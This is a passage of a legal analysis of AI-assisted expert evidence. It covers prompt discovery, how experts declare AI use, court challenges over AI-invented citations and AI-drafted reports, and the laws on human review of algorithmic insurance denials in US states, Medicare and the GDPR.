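The other side will often want the expert's prompts and the whole chat with the AI tool. Since 2010, Rule 26 has protected drafts of the expert's report, in any form, and communications between the expert and the party's lawyer. The protection for communications does not cover the parts that concern the expert's pay, facts or data that the lawyer supplied and the expert considered, or assumptions that the lawyer supplied and the expert relied on.

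A chatbot is not the party's lawyer, so the protection for an expert's communications with that lawyer does not obviously cover the expert's conversations with a chatbot. Under the committee's note to the 2010 amendment, opponents may still ask about an expert's tests, notes of those tests, and discussions with anyone other than counsel. In *Republic of Ecuador v. Hinchee* (2013), a federal appeals court ordered the disclosure of a testifying expert's own notes and emails with other experts. A lawyer seeking an expert's prompts can argue that they are closer to those notes than to a letter from counsel.

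The expert's best reply is that some of the exchange is a draft. If the engineer pasted in a finished paragraph and asked for a clearer version, both versions are probably drafts of the report. If the engineer asked whether the cracks in photograph 12 came from hail, the answer looks more like data. One conversation can contain both, and a judge may then have to order a redacted version.

There appears to be no appellate ruling on a testifying expert's prompts, so lawyers rely on cases about other people's use of AI. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California treated prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had written while testing ChatGPT as the lawyers' protected work, and did not require them to produce prompts that the complaint had not used. In February 2026, a New York judge held in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's own conversations with Anthropic's chatbot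 Claude were neither privileged nor protected work, partly because no lawyer had directed them. But in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month, a Michigan magistrate judge protected the AI material of a woman who was representing herself.

These cases are of limited help to an expert, whose job is to give the court an opinion and defend it. They do suggest that it matters who wrote a prompt. If the insurer's lawyer wrote it and sent it to the engineer, the insurer has a better argument for withholding the wording, but it would still have to disclose any facts in it that the engineer considered.

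In England, the opposing party receives less information by default. It may put written questions to the expert, normally only once and only to clarify the report. The expert must state the substance of their instructions in the report, but a court will not order disclosure of the instructions unless it has reason to think that statement is inaccurate or incomplete. A vague declaration about AI could therefore lead to more questions than a full one.

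In either country the expert should keep the whole exchange, including parts a court may never order anyone to produce. An expert who has deleted it cannot show that it contained only drafting, and may be unable to recall the prompts, as happened to the expert in *Matter of Weber*.

### One report with two declarations

Suppose a fire destroys a furniture shop's stock in Leeds. The owner claims £120,000. The insurer instructs an independent loss adjuster as its expert, who values the stock at £85,500. The adjuster used a language model to extract figures from 640 purchase invoices and to draft one section. A bare declaration might read:

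> I used AI in preparing this report. I checked its output, and the opinions are my own.

This is true, but the owner's accountant can do little with it. The AI might have corrected the commas or produced the £85,500. A declaration that permits scrutiny would be longer:

> On October 5, 2026, I used a language model (name and version in Appendix C) to copy the item, quantity and price from 640 purchase invoices into the table in Appendix D. I compared a random sample of 64 invoices with the table. Three entries were wrong, and correcting them raised my valuation by £1,140 to £85,500. I have not compared the other 576 invoices. The model also wrote a first draft of section 4, on the shop's stock records, which I rewrote after reading the ledgers. I did not use AI to form my opinion on salvage. I have kept all prompts and outputs.

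From this the accountant can estimate that, if the error rate holds, the unchecked invoices contain about 27 more errors, and that correcting them might add roughly £10,000 to the valuation. Three errors are too few for a reliable estimate, and the next ones found could lower the figure. But at a minute per invoice, someone could check the rest in under ten hours, and the sum at stake would justify doing so before the adjuster signs.

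An expert who declared only the model's name and that it had extracted invoice data would arguably have met the February proposal. That declaration would probably fall short of the October recommendation, because the owner would still not know that nine tenths of the table was unchecked.

### The dispute over disclosure

Supporters of disclosure argue that opposing parties cannot test what they cannot see. This argument is strongest when experts use AI for analysis, because the errors can be harder to detect. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal case in Minnesota, an expert's AI-assisted declaration cited academic articles that did not exist, which anyone could discover by looking them up. But nobody reading the Leeds report could tell that a model had copied a quantity wrongly, because the total would look as plausible as a correct one. The JD Supra article argues that disclosure matters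 more for expert reports than for legal briefs, because a judge can check a brief's reasoning against the cases it cites but often has to take an expert's analysis partly on trust.

Critics say it is unclear what counts as AI influence. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that the English proposals could cover even routine preparation and research. Search engines now put an AI summary above their results, so an engineer who looks up the size of hailstones that crack clay tiles may read one without meaning to. Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the council's working group, said in 2025 that it may be "necessary, not to say inevitable" for experts to use modern technology on the material in a case, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Seven key insights*. If nearly every expert has to declare something, readers will soon ignore the declarations.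 Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation* warned in February against declarations that are too wide, generic or inflexible.

One possible rule is that experts must disclose their use of AI if a different answer from it could have changed a fact, figure or conclusion in the report. An expert would then have to declare AI use for the invoice table but not for a grammar check. The engineer who read the search summary but took the hailstone size from a published test would have nothing to declare. This rule would not settle every case, but experts could apply it without having to judge whether the AI had influenced their thinking.

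The other complaint is that disclosure invites needless challenges. The adjuster who admits to three errors in 64 invoices gives the owner's lawyer something to raise in cross-examination, while one who checked nothing and wrote the bare version does not. Experts have some reason to worry. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported in September 2026 on an expert in a multimillion-dollar US lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help create a report. Reed Smith, writing about AI use in evidence more generally, warns that it can expose a party to a wider and more intrusive investigation.

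There seem to be no figures on how often a declaration leads to a challenge, or how many of those challenges are needless. A challenge would be worthwhile in the Leeds case because it might change the valuation by thousands of pounds. If the model had only tidied the prose, an afternoon of questions about it would waste money, but a judge can cut such questioning short. The incentive to stay quiet is harder to deal with. As long as disclosure is voluntary, careful experts who disclose their use of AI will face questions that careless experts avoid by saying nothing. This is a good reason to require every expert to disclose, and to penalise an omission more heavily than an admitted error.

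## How AI-assisted expert evidence is challenged in court

A challenge can start from an expert's declaration of AI use or from a report that reads as though a chatbot wrote it. The opposing lawyer can then run checks, from cheapest to most expensive: look up every citation, ask for the trace, rerun the analysis, compare the report with the AI output, and question the expert about what they checked independently. After that, the lawyer can ask the judge to exclude the evidence or argue that it deserves little weight. Most decisions so far come from outside insurance, but the same steps would work against the engineer in the roof dispute.

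### Checking the citations

Looking up a citation takes a few minutes and needs no technical knowledge. The homeowner's lawyer would find each article, building standard and weather report that the insurer's engineer cites, and read the relevant page.

*Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) challenged a Minnesota law against deepfakes that aim to harm political candidates or influence elections. To defend the law, the state's attorney general filed a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor, on the dangers of AI and deepfakes. Hancock had drafted it with GPT-4o. It cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for another, according to Dyer, Karim and Park (*How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, 2025). The plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude the declaration. The attorney general's lawyers apologised and said they had not known about the errors, but the judge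 excluded the declaration and refused a corrected version, according to the law review article *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence*. She did not fault Hancock for using AI in his research, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI*. Kennedys reports that Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, has since referred to the case in a judgment on the misuse of AI.

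A smaller error arose in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), a copyright case in which the parties disagreed about how large a sample of prompts and outputs Anthropic should produce from its chatbot, Claude. A declaration from Anthropic's expert credited an article to people who had never written together. The link led to a real article, but Anthropic's side had used Claude to format the citations, and it had garbled this one. The plaintiffs raised the problem at a hearing, and Anthropic replied that a manual check had missed it. The judge struck only the paragraph containing the citation, but wrote that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration.

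In *LeDouxx v. Outliers*, decided in August 2026, a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert report that contained citations invented by AI. The plaintiff had filed the report to oppose summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial. According to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyer had conceded that she helped prepare the expert reports in the case and that the false citations came from two AI tools she did not understand how to use. The experts had apparently not verified the citations. The judge held that the invented citations made the opinions unreliable under Rule 702. Without the report, the plaintiff had too little evidence and lost the case.

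A false citation shows that nobody on that side checked the source properly. The opinion may still be right, since deepfakes may well mislead voters whatever Hancock cited, and the error may not come from AI, since people also misremember titles and authors. A list of real articles proves even less, because an article may not support the sentence that cites it. Drug and Device Law Blog's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026) argues that *Kohls* reached the right result for the wrong reason, and that the deeper problem is whether the person who signed the report is really the expert. That seems right, because if GPT-4o had cited only real articles, Hancock's declaration would have passed a check for false citations even though the model had helped to draft it.

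### Asking for the trace

The lawyer next asks for the prompts, the outputs, the model version and the files that the expert uploaded. The first federal decision requiring an expert to disclose AI prompts appears to have come in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a lawsuit over a petroleum storage terminal in Connecticut, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026). Shell wanted the prompts that the foundation's expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, had allegedly used to narrow Shell's documents down to a workable number. In May 2026 a magistrate judge agreed that this narrowing was part of her method.

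The foundation and Shell had agreed not to demand each other's expert "notes, drafts, or communications". According to Arun's *Using AI for expert witness work*, the judge held that this wording did not clearly cover prompts. The foundation also argued that Oreskes had used search terms, not prompts, but according to Dechert, this argument failed because her research assistant had written "prompts" in a sworn declaration. The judge ordered the foundation to disclose any prompts or queries, or to swear that there were none. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that the foundation maintains they do not exist. The district judge put the order on hold while reviewing it, and it was still under challenge in late August.

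If the ruling survives, it could matter a good deal in disability claims, where a physician might have a language model choose the fifty most relevant pages from ten years of medical records and never see the rest. The case also suggests that a request should cover prompts, queries and search terms in any tool, whether the expert or an assistant typed them, and ask for a sworn statement if there are none.

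If the expert cannot produce a trace, as in *Matter of Weber*, the opponent can argue that nobody can test the result. But the expert may not have hidden anything, since some software deletes conversations automatically. A complete trace can also mislead. *AI prompts in discovery* (Swift, 2026) predicts that people who know a court may read their prompts will move to private accounts, or ask for five versions of an argument and choose the one they wanted. The opponent's discovery request should therefore cover personal accounts and discarded outputs.

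### Rerunning the analysis

The owner's engineer can use the trace to run the same forty photographs through the same version of the insurer's classifier. If the result is 200 square feet again, that would support the insurer's record but would not show that the figure is accurate. If the result is 240, the software has changed or the record is incomplete, and either figure could be wrong.

Checking part of the output against a fact that someone can look up is often more useful. In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a patent case in Delaware, the defendant's damages expert relied on a tool called Derwent, which scores how important a patent is compared with others. The expert could not explain how it calculated the score. The judge found this especially concerning because Derwent's machine learning had apparently named the wrong owner for the patents in the case, Dyer and colleagues report. In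 the roof dispute, the owner might find that the software estimated the roof's age at 20 years when the building permit shows it is eight. This would not prove the hail figure wrong, because a different model may produce each result, but the engineer would have to explain why the hail figure is reliable when the age estimate is not.

### Comparing the report with the AI output

The most detailed example of such a challenge comes from a Texas trial about the 2020 explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, which killed three people. A hose had leaked flammable gas, and the plaintiffs blamed 3M, which inspected the factory's gas detectors. 3M hired Josh Autenrieth, a mechanical engineer, to assess whether its work had met the standard of care. He received $90,000 for a 30-page report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). One of the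 plaintiffs' lawyers noticed that a five-page exhibit read like AI writing and demanded the chat history. Autenrieth's deposition (questioning under oath before trial) stopped for three hours while he gathered the 350-page history.

404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* published the prompts. Autenrieth had asked ChatGPT for an "exceptional" report that defended 3M and would "show how 3M is 0% at fault". According to Swift, the model returned a draft seventeen minutes later. The draft opened by describing the assignment in neutral terms and concluded that 3M had "0% technical causative responsibility". Autenrieth had also asked the model to explain why his background suited him to give the opinion. He uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

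Large parts of Autenrieth's report were identical to ChatGPT's first version, according to Irish Legal News. The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had created more than 80% of it, CBS News reports. Autenrieth admitted at trial that most of the report came from ChatGPT but stood by his credentials.

In August 2026 the jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded 24 plaintiffs $61.5 million (ABC13 Houston, *Jury awards Watson Grinding explosion survivors more than $61 million*, 2026). 3M plans to appeal. It is hard to know how much the prompts affected the verdict. Another jury had awarded $118 million against 3M in November 2025, and a third found in May 2026 that only Watson Grinding's negligence had caused the explosion (Casady, *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial*, 2026).

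Passages in an expert's report that match another source show where the wording came from, but not that it is false or that the expert disagrees with it. US lawyers may also help their experts write reports, so borrowed wording is not enough to disqualify an expert. The percentage of matching text depends on what the challenger counts, since a report can contain pages of background that nobody disputes.

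The order of events and the expert's edits usually help show whether the expert reached the conclusion independently and whether anyone checked the draft. If an engineer's notes from the roof inspection attribute the cracks to wear, and the first prompt came a day later, the model may only have written up the engineer's conclusion. If the conclusion first appears in the prompt, the expert needs to show some other basis for it. A correction such as replacing "all slopes inspected" with "north slope not photographed" is good evidence that someone compared the draft with the photographs. If an error like that was left uncorrected, probably nobody compared them.

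An opponent can also test a slanted prompt by reversing it. The plaintiffs in Houston could have given the same documents to the same model and asked it to show that 3M was entirely at fault. If the model had produced an equally confident report, the jury would have had little reason to trust the first one. The test would not show who was at fault, and an expert could still rely on any independent measurements.

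### Questioning the expert

An expert's use of AI sometimes first comes out at a deposition. *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care* was a Utah case under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over false bills. The plaintiff's expert gave an opinion on whether an anesthesia practice had lawfully billed Medicare and Medicaid. His 2025 deposition revealed that he had used ChatGPT to help draft his report and had not verified it. The report was apparently full of misquotations and false citations, and the plaintiff's side had not known.

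A general question such as "Did you check the AI's work?" invites a general answer. More useful questions for the roofing engineer would be:

- What had you concluded before you saw the software's result?
- Which of its labels did you compare with the tiles themselves?
- How many did you change, and why?
- What would you have needed to see to reject its figure?
- Without the software, what would your opinion be, and on what evidence?

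An engineer who cannot answer questions about an AI-generated result has probably not tested it. Another engineer might still be able to defend the same figure, so the failure casts more doubt on this witness than on the figure for the roof. A confident answer does not prove that the figure is correct, either. In *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*, an Expert Witness Institute article on *Kohls*, Mosby (2026) warns experts not to assume that they will spot errors "by eye" because the subject is their own. Hancock, an expert on AI and misinformation, missed invented citations in a declaration about AI.

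In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a federal judge in New York refused to exclude the testimony of an expert who had used ChatGPT to check his opinion. The plaintiff's expert said that the head of an axe had come loose because the maker relied on weak adhesive, and that a pin through the head and handle would have been safer. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT for the best way to secure a "hammer head to the handle", and its answer supported him. The defendant argued that this made his testimony unreliable. According to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*, the judge saw little risk that ChatGPT had impaired the expert's judgment, because he had drawn on decades of experience and reached his opinion first. The ruling does not mean that ChatGPT's agreement strengthened the opinion.

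Lawyers can also put these questions to professionals who record what they saw and heard. In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an English case, a social worker used Microsoft Copilot in an assessment. A lawyer questioning a social worker about such an assessment would want to know which observations came from the visits and which wording came from Copilot. Similar questions apply to a loss adjuster who uses software to turn site notes into a report.

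Lawyers can ask their own experts all these questions before filing anything. The judge in *Kohls* suggested that lawyers may have to ask whether an expert used AI and how the expert verified the result.

### Exclusion or less weight

The challenger must then decide what to ask for. A motion to exclude the whole opinion makes sense if the AI error affects the opinion's basis, or if the other side has no further evidence on the point. If the error affects one paragraph, the judge may strike only that paragraph, as in *Concord*. Dyer and colleagues conclude from the cases that courts impose greater penalties for greater errors. The results fit that conclusion, but there are only a few, and the stage of the case probably matters too. The judges in *Kohls* and *Concord* were deciding preliminary questions themselves. At a jury trial, a judge might leave a badly formatted citation to cross-examination.

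A party challenging an expert does not always want the expert's evidence excluded. In the Houston trial, 3M tried to disqualify Autenrieth, but the plaintiffs called him to the stand themselves, so the jury heard about the prompts.

The side that hired the expert may try to replace them, as the plaintiff did in the Utah case. The defendants asked for exclusion, costs, and the disqualification of the plaintiff and the plaintiff's lawyers, according to The Texas Lawbook. They pointed out that another of the plaintiff's experts had cited the faulty report. The court paused the case in August 2025, and it ended the next month without objection from either side, before the judge had ruled on any of these requests. The case therefore sets no precedent on AI-assisted evidence, but it shows how one unchecked report can undermine another that cites it. The same problem can arise in a property claim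 when an estimator prices the area that an engineer measured. If the judge excludes the engineer, the estimator's price may no longer have any basis in evidence.

### What carries over to insurance disputes

No widely reported ruling from 2025 or 2026 seems to decide whether an AI-assisted expert may testify in an insurance dispute. Lesser-known rulings may exist, because judges often decide motions to exclude experts in short orders that few people read. Most disputed claims also settle before anyone files such a motion.

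Several insurance cases have involved AI errors in court filings by lawyers or parties, a separate problem from challenges to expert evidence. In August 2026, lawyers for State Farm admitted that their motions cited cases that do not exist (Capriel, 2026, *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations*). A federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts coverage dispute because three filings contained fictitious citations (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). An Australian judge refused a 33-page AI-generated pleading from a man suing over a declined disability claim (Romero, 2026, *Court refuses "AI slop" filing in TAL disability insurance case*). A judge can reject such a filing or punish the lawyer without excluding evidence of the loss, whereas excluding an expert may leave the policyholder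 with no evidence.

Judges already exclude experts from storm cases for reasons unrelated to AI, and those rulings are probably the best guide to how they would treat the roof classifier. Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog's *Insurance Company Prevails in Hail Damage Claim Dispute* describes a case in which the court excluded the opinions of the policyholder's expert. He had relied on a manufacturer's marketing materials to conclude that hail damages fiberboard more easily, without confirming this with tests or independent literature. He had also ruled out failed seams as a cause without reading a key document that identified them. An engineer who takes a classifier's "95% accuracy" from the vendor's brochure relies on the same kind of source, and one who reads only an AI summary of the claim file could miss a key document just as easily.

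Another expert found clear signs of a severe hailstorm but did not connect them to the May 1, 2022 storm in the owner's claim. The weather report attached to the expert's report listed eleven earlier hailstorms at the property. The court held that the opinion on causation was irrelevant, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Roofing Expert’s Causation Opinion Excluded*. A classifier that labels a crack "hail" also fails to connect the damage to a particular storm, because the label has no date.

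In June 2026 a federal judge in Texas excluded two experts from a dispute about storm damage to two commercial buildings. The judge ruled for the insurer because the policyholder had no evidence from which a jury could separate covered from uncovered damage, according to Mealey's *Experts Nixed, Insurer Granted Summary Judgment In Storm Damage Coverage Dispute* (2026). A hail classifier is meant to make that separation, so an owner's engineer might rely on one to distinguish hail damage from wear. If the judge then rejected the software, the owner could lose the whole contract claim.

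Of the AI rulings, *Jackson* is probably the most applicable to insurance disputes, because it concerned commercial tools whose scores an expert used to calculate an amount of money. The expert did understand how the second tool, IPLytics, worked, but he gave equal weight to each of its inputs, including the number of inventors on a patent, without explaining how they related to the patent's value. The judge rejected that analysis too. Similarly, a roofing engineer might know that the classifier's threshold is 0.80 but have no reason for using it on tile roofs. The insurer's best answer would be a validation study on tile roofs at that threshold.

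*LeDouxx* is a warning mainly for policyholders, who usually have to prove the loss. *Ferlito* helps an engineer for either side who inspected the roof and wrote down an opinion before using a chatbot. These are all trial court decisions, so other judges may find them persuasive but need not follow them.

Some states have stricter rules about who prepares medical reports in workers' compensation insurance. In California, section 4628 of the Labor Code requires the physician who signs a medical-legal report to compose its conclusions. Someone else may excerpt the patient's records, but the physician must review the excerpts. In *Kiesha Birdsong*, a Workers' Compensation Appeals Board case that did not involve AI, the trial judge relied partly on section 4628 in refusing to admit a treating doctor's reports, because other people had signed them and nothing confirmed that whoever signed them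 had examined the patient.

If a language model summarises the records or drafts the conclusions, an insurer or injured worker could argue that the physician has not met these requirements. The physician might reply that the section restricts only what other people may do, and that software is not a person. An article from NAWCJ, an association of workers' compensation judges, raises but does not settle the question of how the reporting rules apply to a physician who uses AI.

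### Whether "the expert checked it" was enough

The table shows what the expert or the expert's side had done to check the AI's work in the cases where AI use became an issue before trial.

| Case | Checking of the AI's work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kohls* | None that caught two invented articles | Declaration excluded |
| *Concord* | A manual citation check that missed the error | One paragraph struck |
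| *LeDouxx* | Apparently none by the experts | Report excluded; plaintiff lost |
| *Khoury* (Utah) | None | Case ended before a ruling |
| *Jackson* | Expert could not explain one tool's score or justify the inputs to the other | Testimony excluded |
| *Ferlito* | Expert had already reached the opinion without AI | Testimony admitted |

No court in these cases accepted an AI-generated analysis because an expert said they had checked it. *Ferlito* comes closest, but the expert there used a chatbot to check their own opinion. The expert in *Matter of Weber* also used a chatbot as a cross-check, and the court did not believe him. The difference is that the axe opinion in *Ferlito* did not depend on the chatbot's output, while the calculation in *Weber* had serious faults apart from the use of Copilot.

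Lawyers challenge experts when they find errors, and they have little reason to challenge one who has corrected every error. Careless experts are therefore overrepresented in the cases that reach a judge, so those cases do not show that careful checking fails.

An expert is safest when their opinion would stand without the AI output. This is not always possible, for instance when a model has labelled several thousand tiles or copied figures from hundreds of invoices. *Concord* suggests that merely saying the output was checked manually carries little weight once the other side has found a mistake the check should have caught. An engineer would do better to testify that they compared 60 of the classifier's labels with the tiles on the roof, disagreed with four and corrected the area. The owner's lawyer could still ask about the tiles nobody compared, but would have an error rate to argue about,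 and the judge would know what the engineer had done.

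## What the law counts as human review

Insurers whose software recommends denials often defend them by pointing to the employee who approved each one. Whether that approval counts as human review depends on the law that applies. Suppose a health insurer's algorithm marks treatment requests for denial, and a nurse who can change any of these decisions approves 200 denials a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the nurse has an average of 2.4 minutes for each denial.

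A law can require a person to take part, be competent, see the file, have enough time, be able to change the result, and give reasons for the individual case. The insurer in this example has a person with authority, but it has not shown that it meets any of the other conditions.

### State laws that require a person to decide

California's SB 1120 took effect on January 1, 2025. It governs utilization review, in which an insurer checks whether care is medically necessary. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may deny or modify care as medically unnecessary. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. Software may not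 deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity.

The patient is entitled to a written explanation with the criteria and clinical reasons. The letter to the patient's doctor must also give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the doctor can call that person about the patient. The act sets deadlines for most decisions, normally five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, but no minimum time for reading a file.

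Reed Smith (2024) called the act "both prescriptive and vague". One sentence bars software only from denying, delaying or modifying care, but the next reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician. Read literally, the second sentence would stop software from approving care on its own. The ban on delay is also unclear, because if software approves easy requests in seconds and queues the rest for a nurse, a patient in the queue could argue that the software delayed their care.

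The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), in force since June 11, 2026, imposes nearly the same duties on the clinician but makes clear that algorithms may approve requests. Insurers may not use them to deny care as medically unnecessary without human review. The denial notice must list the credentials and specialties of the provider who had "clinical oversight" of the decision, a phrase that could describe a supervisor who never opened the file.

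Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), effective after June 30, 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually. The director must use "independent medical judgment" and cannot deny care solely because another source, such as a nurse or an algorithm, recommended denial. The act does not mention AI, list the records the director must read, or require written reasons.

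Under the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025), which took effect that October, software "may not deny, delay or modify health care services". Insurers must also report every quarter whether they used AI in making adverse decisions, so legislators evidently expected AI to assist with some denials. The law leaves the reviewer's qualifications to an existing section of the insurance code, which generally requires a physician, alone or on a panel.

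Texas has the broadest wording. SB 815, which applies to plans issued or renewed since January 1, 2026, bars reviewers from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". If a nurse adopts an algorithm's recommendation, the patient can argue that the algorithm partly made the decision, however carefully the nurse read the chart. The Texas Legislature also defined automated systems to include those that only suggest or recommend a conclusion, which supports that argument.

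The insurer can reply that an earlier committee version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* expressly barred using software to "suggest" or "recommend" a denial, or to help make one. Legislators removed those words, arguably because they wanted to allow recommendations. The patient's reading fits the final text better, but there seems to be no ruling yet. The act permits software for administrative support and fraud detection. Another provision requires the denial notice to include the principal reasons and the clinical basis.

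Most of these rules apply only when the insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. They usually do not cover denials made because the policy excludes the treatment or a form was missing. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' health claims themselves.

### Laws that forbid only sole reliance

Other laws restrict the algorithm but set few requirements for the human reviewer. Nebraska's prior authorization statute prohibits basing relevant coverage decisions solely on an AI-based algorithm, according to Mondaq. An insurer could argue that the nurse's approval satisfies this clause because a person made the final decision. A patient could answer that if the nurse added nothing, the algorithm was still the only basis for the denial. The clause alone does not specify how much the nurse had to add.

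Indiana's HB 1271, in force since July 1, 2026, is more specific. It covers downcoding, in which an insurer changes a billing code to one that pays less. Holland & Knight (2026) report that an insurer may not use AI as the sole basis for downcoding a claim unless a healthcare professional reviews the patient's medical record. Reading only the algorithm's output would not meet that condition.

Several states combine a ban on sole reliance with a rule about who decides. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a roundup from a company that runs health insurance conferences, describes three of them:

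- In Iowa, since July 2026, a qualified reviewer or clinical peer has had to make the final decision on a denial.
- In Georgia, from January 2027, a licensed health care provider must review and approve an adverse decision.
- In Utah, also from January 2027, an adverse decision must rest on the reviewer's independent medical judgment.

Colorado's health insurance law, *HB26-1139* (2026), similarly prohibits medical-necessity denials based solely on AI output without human review by a licensed clinician or another competent regulated professional. It takes effect in January 2027.

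RISE Health concludes that all seven state laws passed in 2026 share the principle that an algorithm does not make the final decision. That is roughly right, but a reviewer who "approves" a denial may do much less than one who must exercise independent judgment. Documentation requirements also differ. In Iowa, the insurer's review organization must give the provider who requested the care, but not the patient, a written attestation of the reviewer's qualifications, according to the National Law Review (2026).

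### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide federal Medicare benefits, mostly to people over 65. They follow federal rules instead of state insurance laws like SB 1120. Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the decision. The plan must also consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes.

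In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility, but cannot end the care based on that prediction alone. The plan must first reassess the patient's condition. If the algorithm predicted 17 days, a nurse who stopped payment on day 17 without reassessing the patient would break the rule, even if the nurse had full authority to extend the stay.

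RISE Health reports that CMS later considered more specific AI rules for the 2026 plan year but did not adopt them. The existing requirements still apply to decisions that involve AI.

### Property and casualty claims

The laws on medical necessity do not help the owner of the hail-damaged roof. The NAIC's model bulletin covers property insurers, but under it, human involvement in the final decision is one factor in how closely an insurer should control an AI system. The bulletin does not require a person to make that decision.

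Florida came close to passing such a requirement. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) covered insurers, workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organizations. It would have allowed AI to recommend a denial or a reduced payment but required a "qualified human professional" to make the decision. Where AI had assisted with the claim, that person would have had to:

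1. analyze the facts and the policy independently of the AI system;
2. review the accuracy of the system's output; and
3. determine that the claim was not payable or that the payment should be reduced.

This would have covered the roof claim, because a $6,000 offer on a $90,000 claim reduces the payment. The adjuster could not have adopted the classifier's figure after only glancing at the printout. But a "qualified" person was anyone with authority under Florida's insurance code to adjust or deny the claim, so the adjuster would not have needed to know anything about tile.

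An earlier bill, published by the Florida Senate in 2025, required only that a qualified person had "reviewed, approved, and signed off" on a denial. The 2026 text set out what that person had to do before signing, but it was weaker on identifying them. Insurance Journal's *Florida House Panel Passes Bill Requiring Human Touch on Claims Denials* (2025) described the bill that December as requiring insurers to identify the professional who made the decision. Under the final version, the denial letter would have given an identifier instead of a name, along with a statement that AI was not the sole basis for the denial, which the insurer could have printed on every letter.

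The House passed the bill 108–0 on March 5, 2026, but it died in the Senate Rules Committee eight days later, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) history. The Senate's companion bill died the same day. Florida has no such law, though the legislature may try again. *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reports that the new House speaker, Sam Garrison, urged members in November to treat the dangers of AI as urgent.

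Colorado has enacted a broader law that defines human review in detail. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about consumers, and it lists insurance "claims adjudication" as one of its subjects. From January 1, 2027, a consumer who receives an adverse decision can request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision and must:

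- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in conducting the review;
- not default to the system's output; and
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The primary evidence for the roof would include the photographs and arguably the roof itself, if someone could still inspect it. The reviewer would also need to know that nobody had tested the classifier on tile, a material limitation.

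The right to review applies only after the decision, only when the consumer requests a review, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act covers only systems that process personal data, and an insurer might argue that photographs of a roof are not personal data, even though the claim file links them to a named owner. The definition of an important decision excludes fraud-prevention activities, and whether an insurer must comply also depends on the act's exemptions. Only the attorney general can enforce the right to review. However, the insurer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse decision.

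### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any insurance claim made by an individual. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing to pay an insurance claim normally has such an effect.

An automated decision is allowed as an exception if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. When an insurer relies on the contract or on consent, the claimant can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the insurer needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

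Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 warn companies not to fabricate human involvement, and a routine approval does not take a decision outside the article. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

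#### When a score is the decision

In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a low score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave the borrower without effective protection, because the lender could not explain a score that it had not calculated.

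The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that sells fraud scores to insurers. If adjusters almost always refuse to pay when the score exceeds 0.9, the vendor may be making the automated decision, even though an adjuster signs every letter. If a high score only leads to an ordinary investigation, the argument is much weaker. The case was about credit, so a claimant would have to persuade a court to extend the reasoning to insurance.

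#### What explanation the claimant can demand

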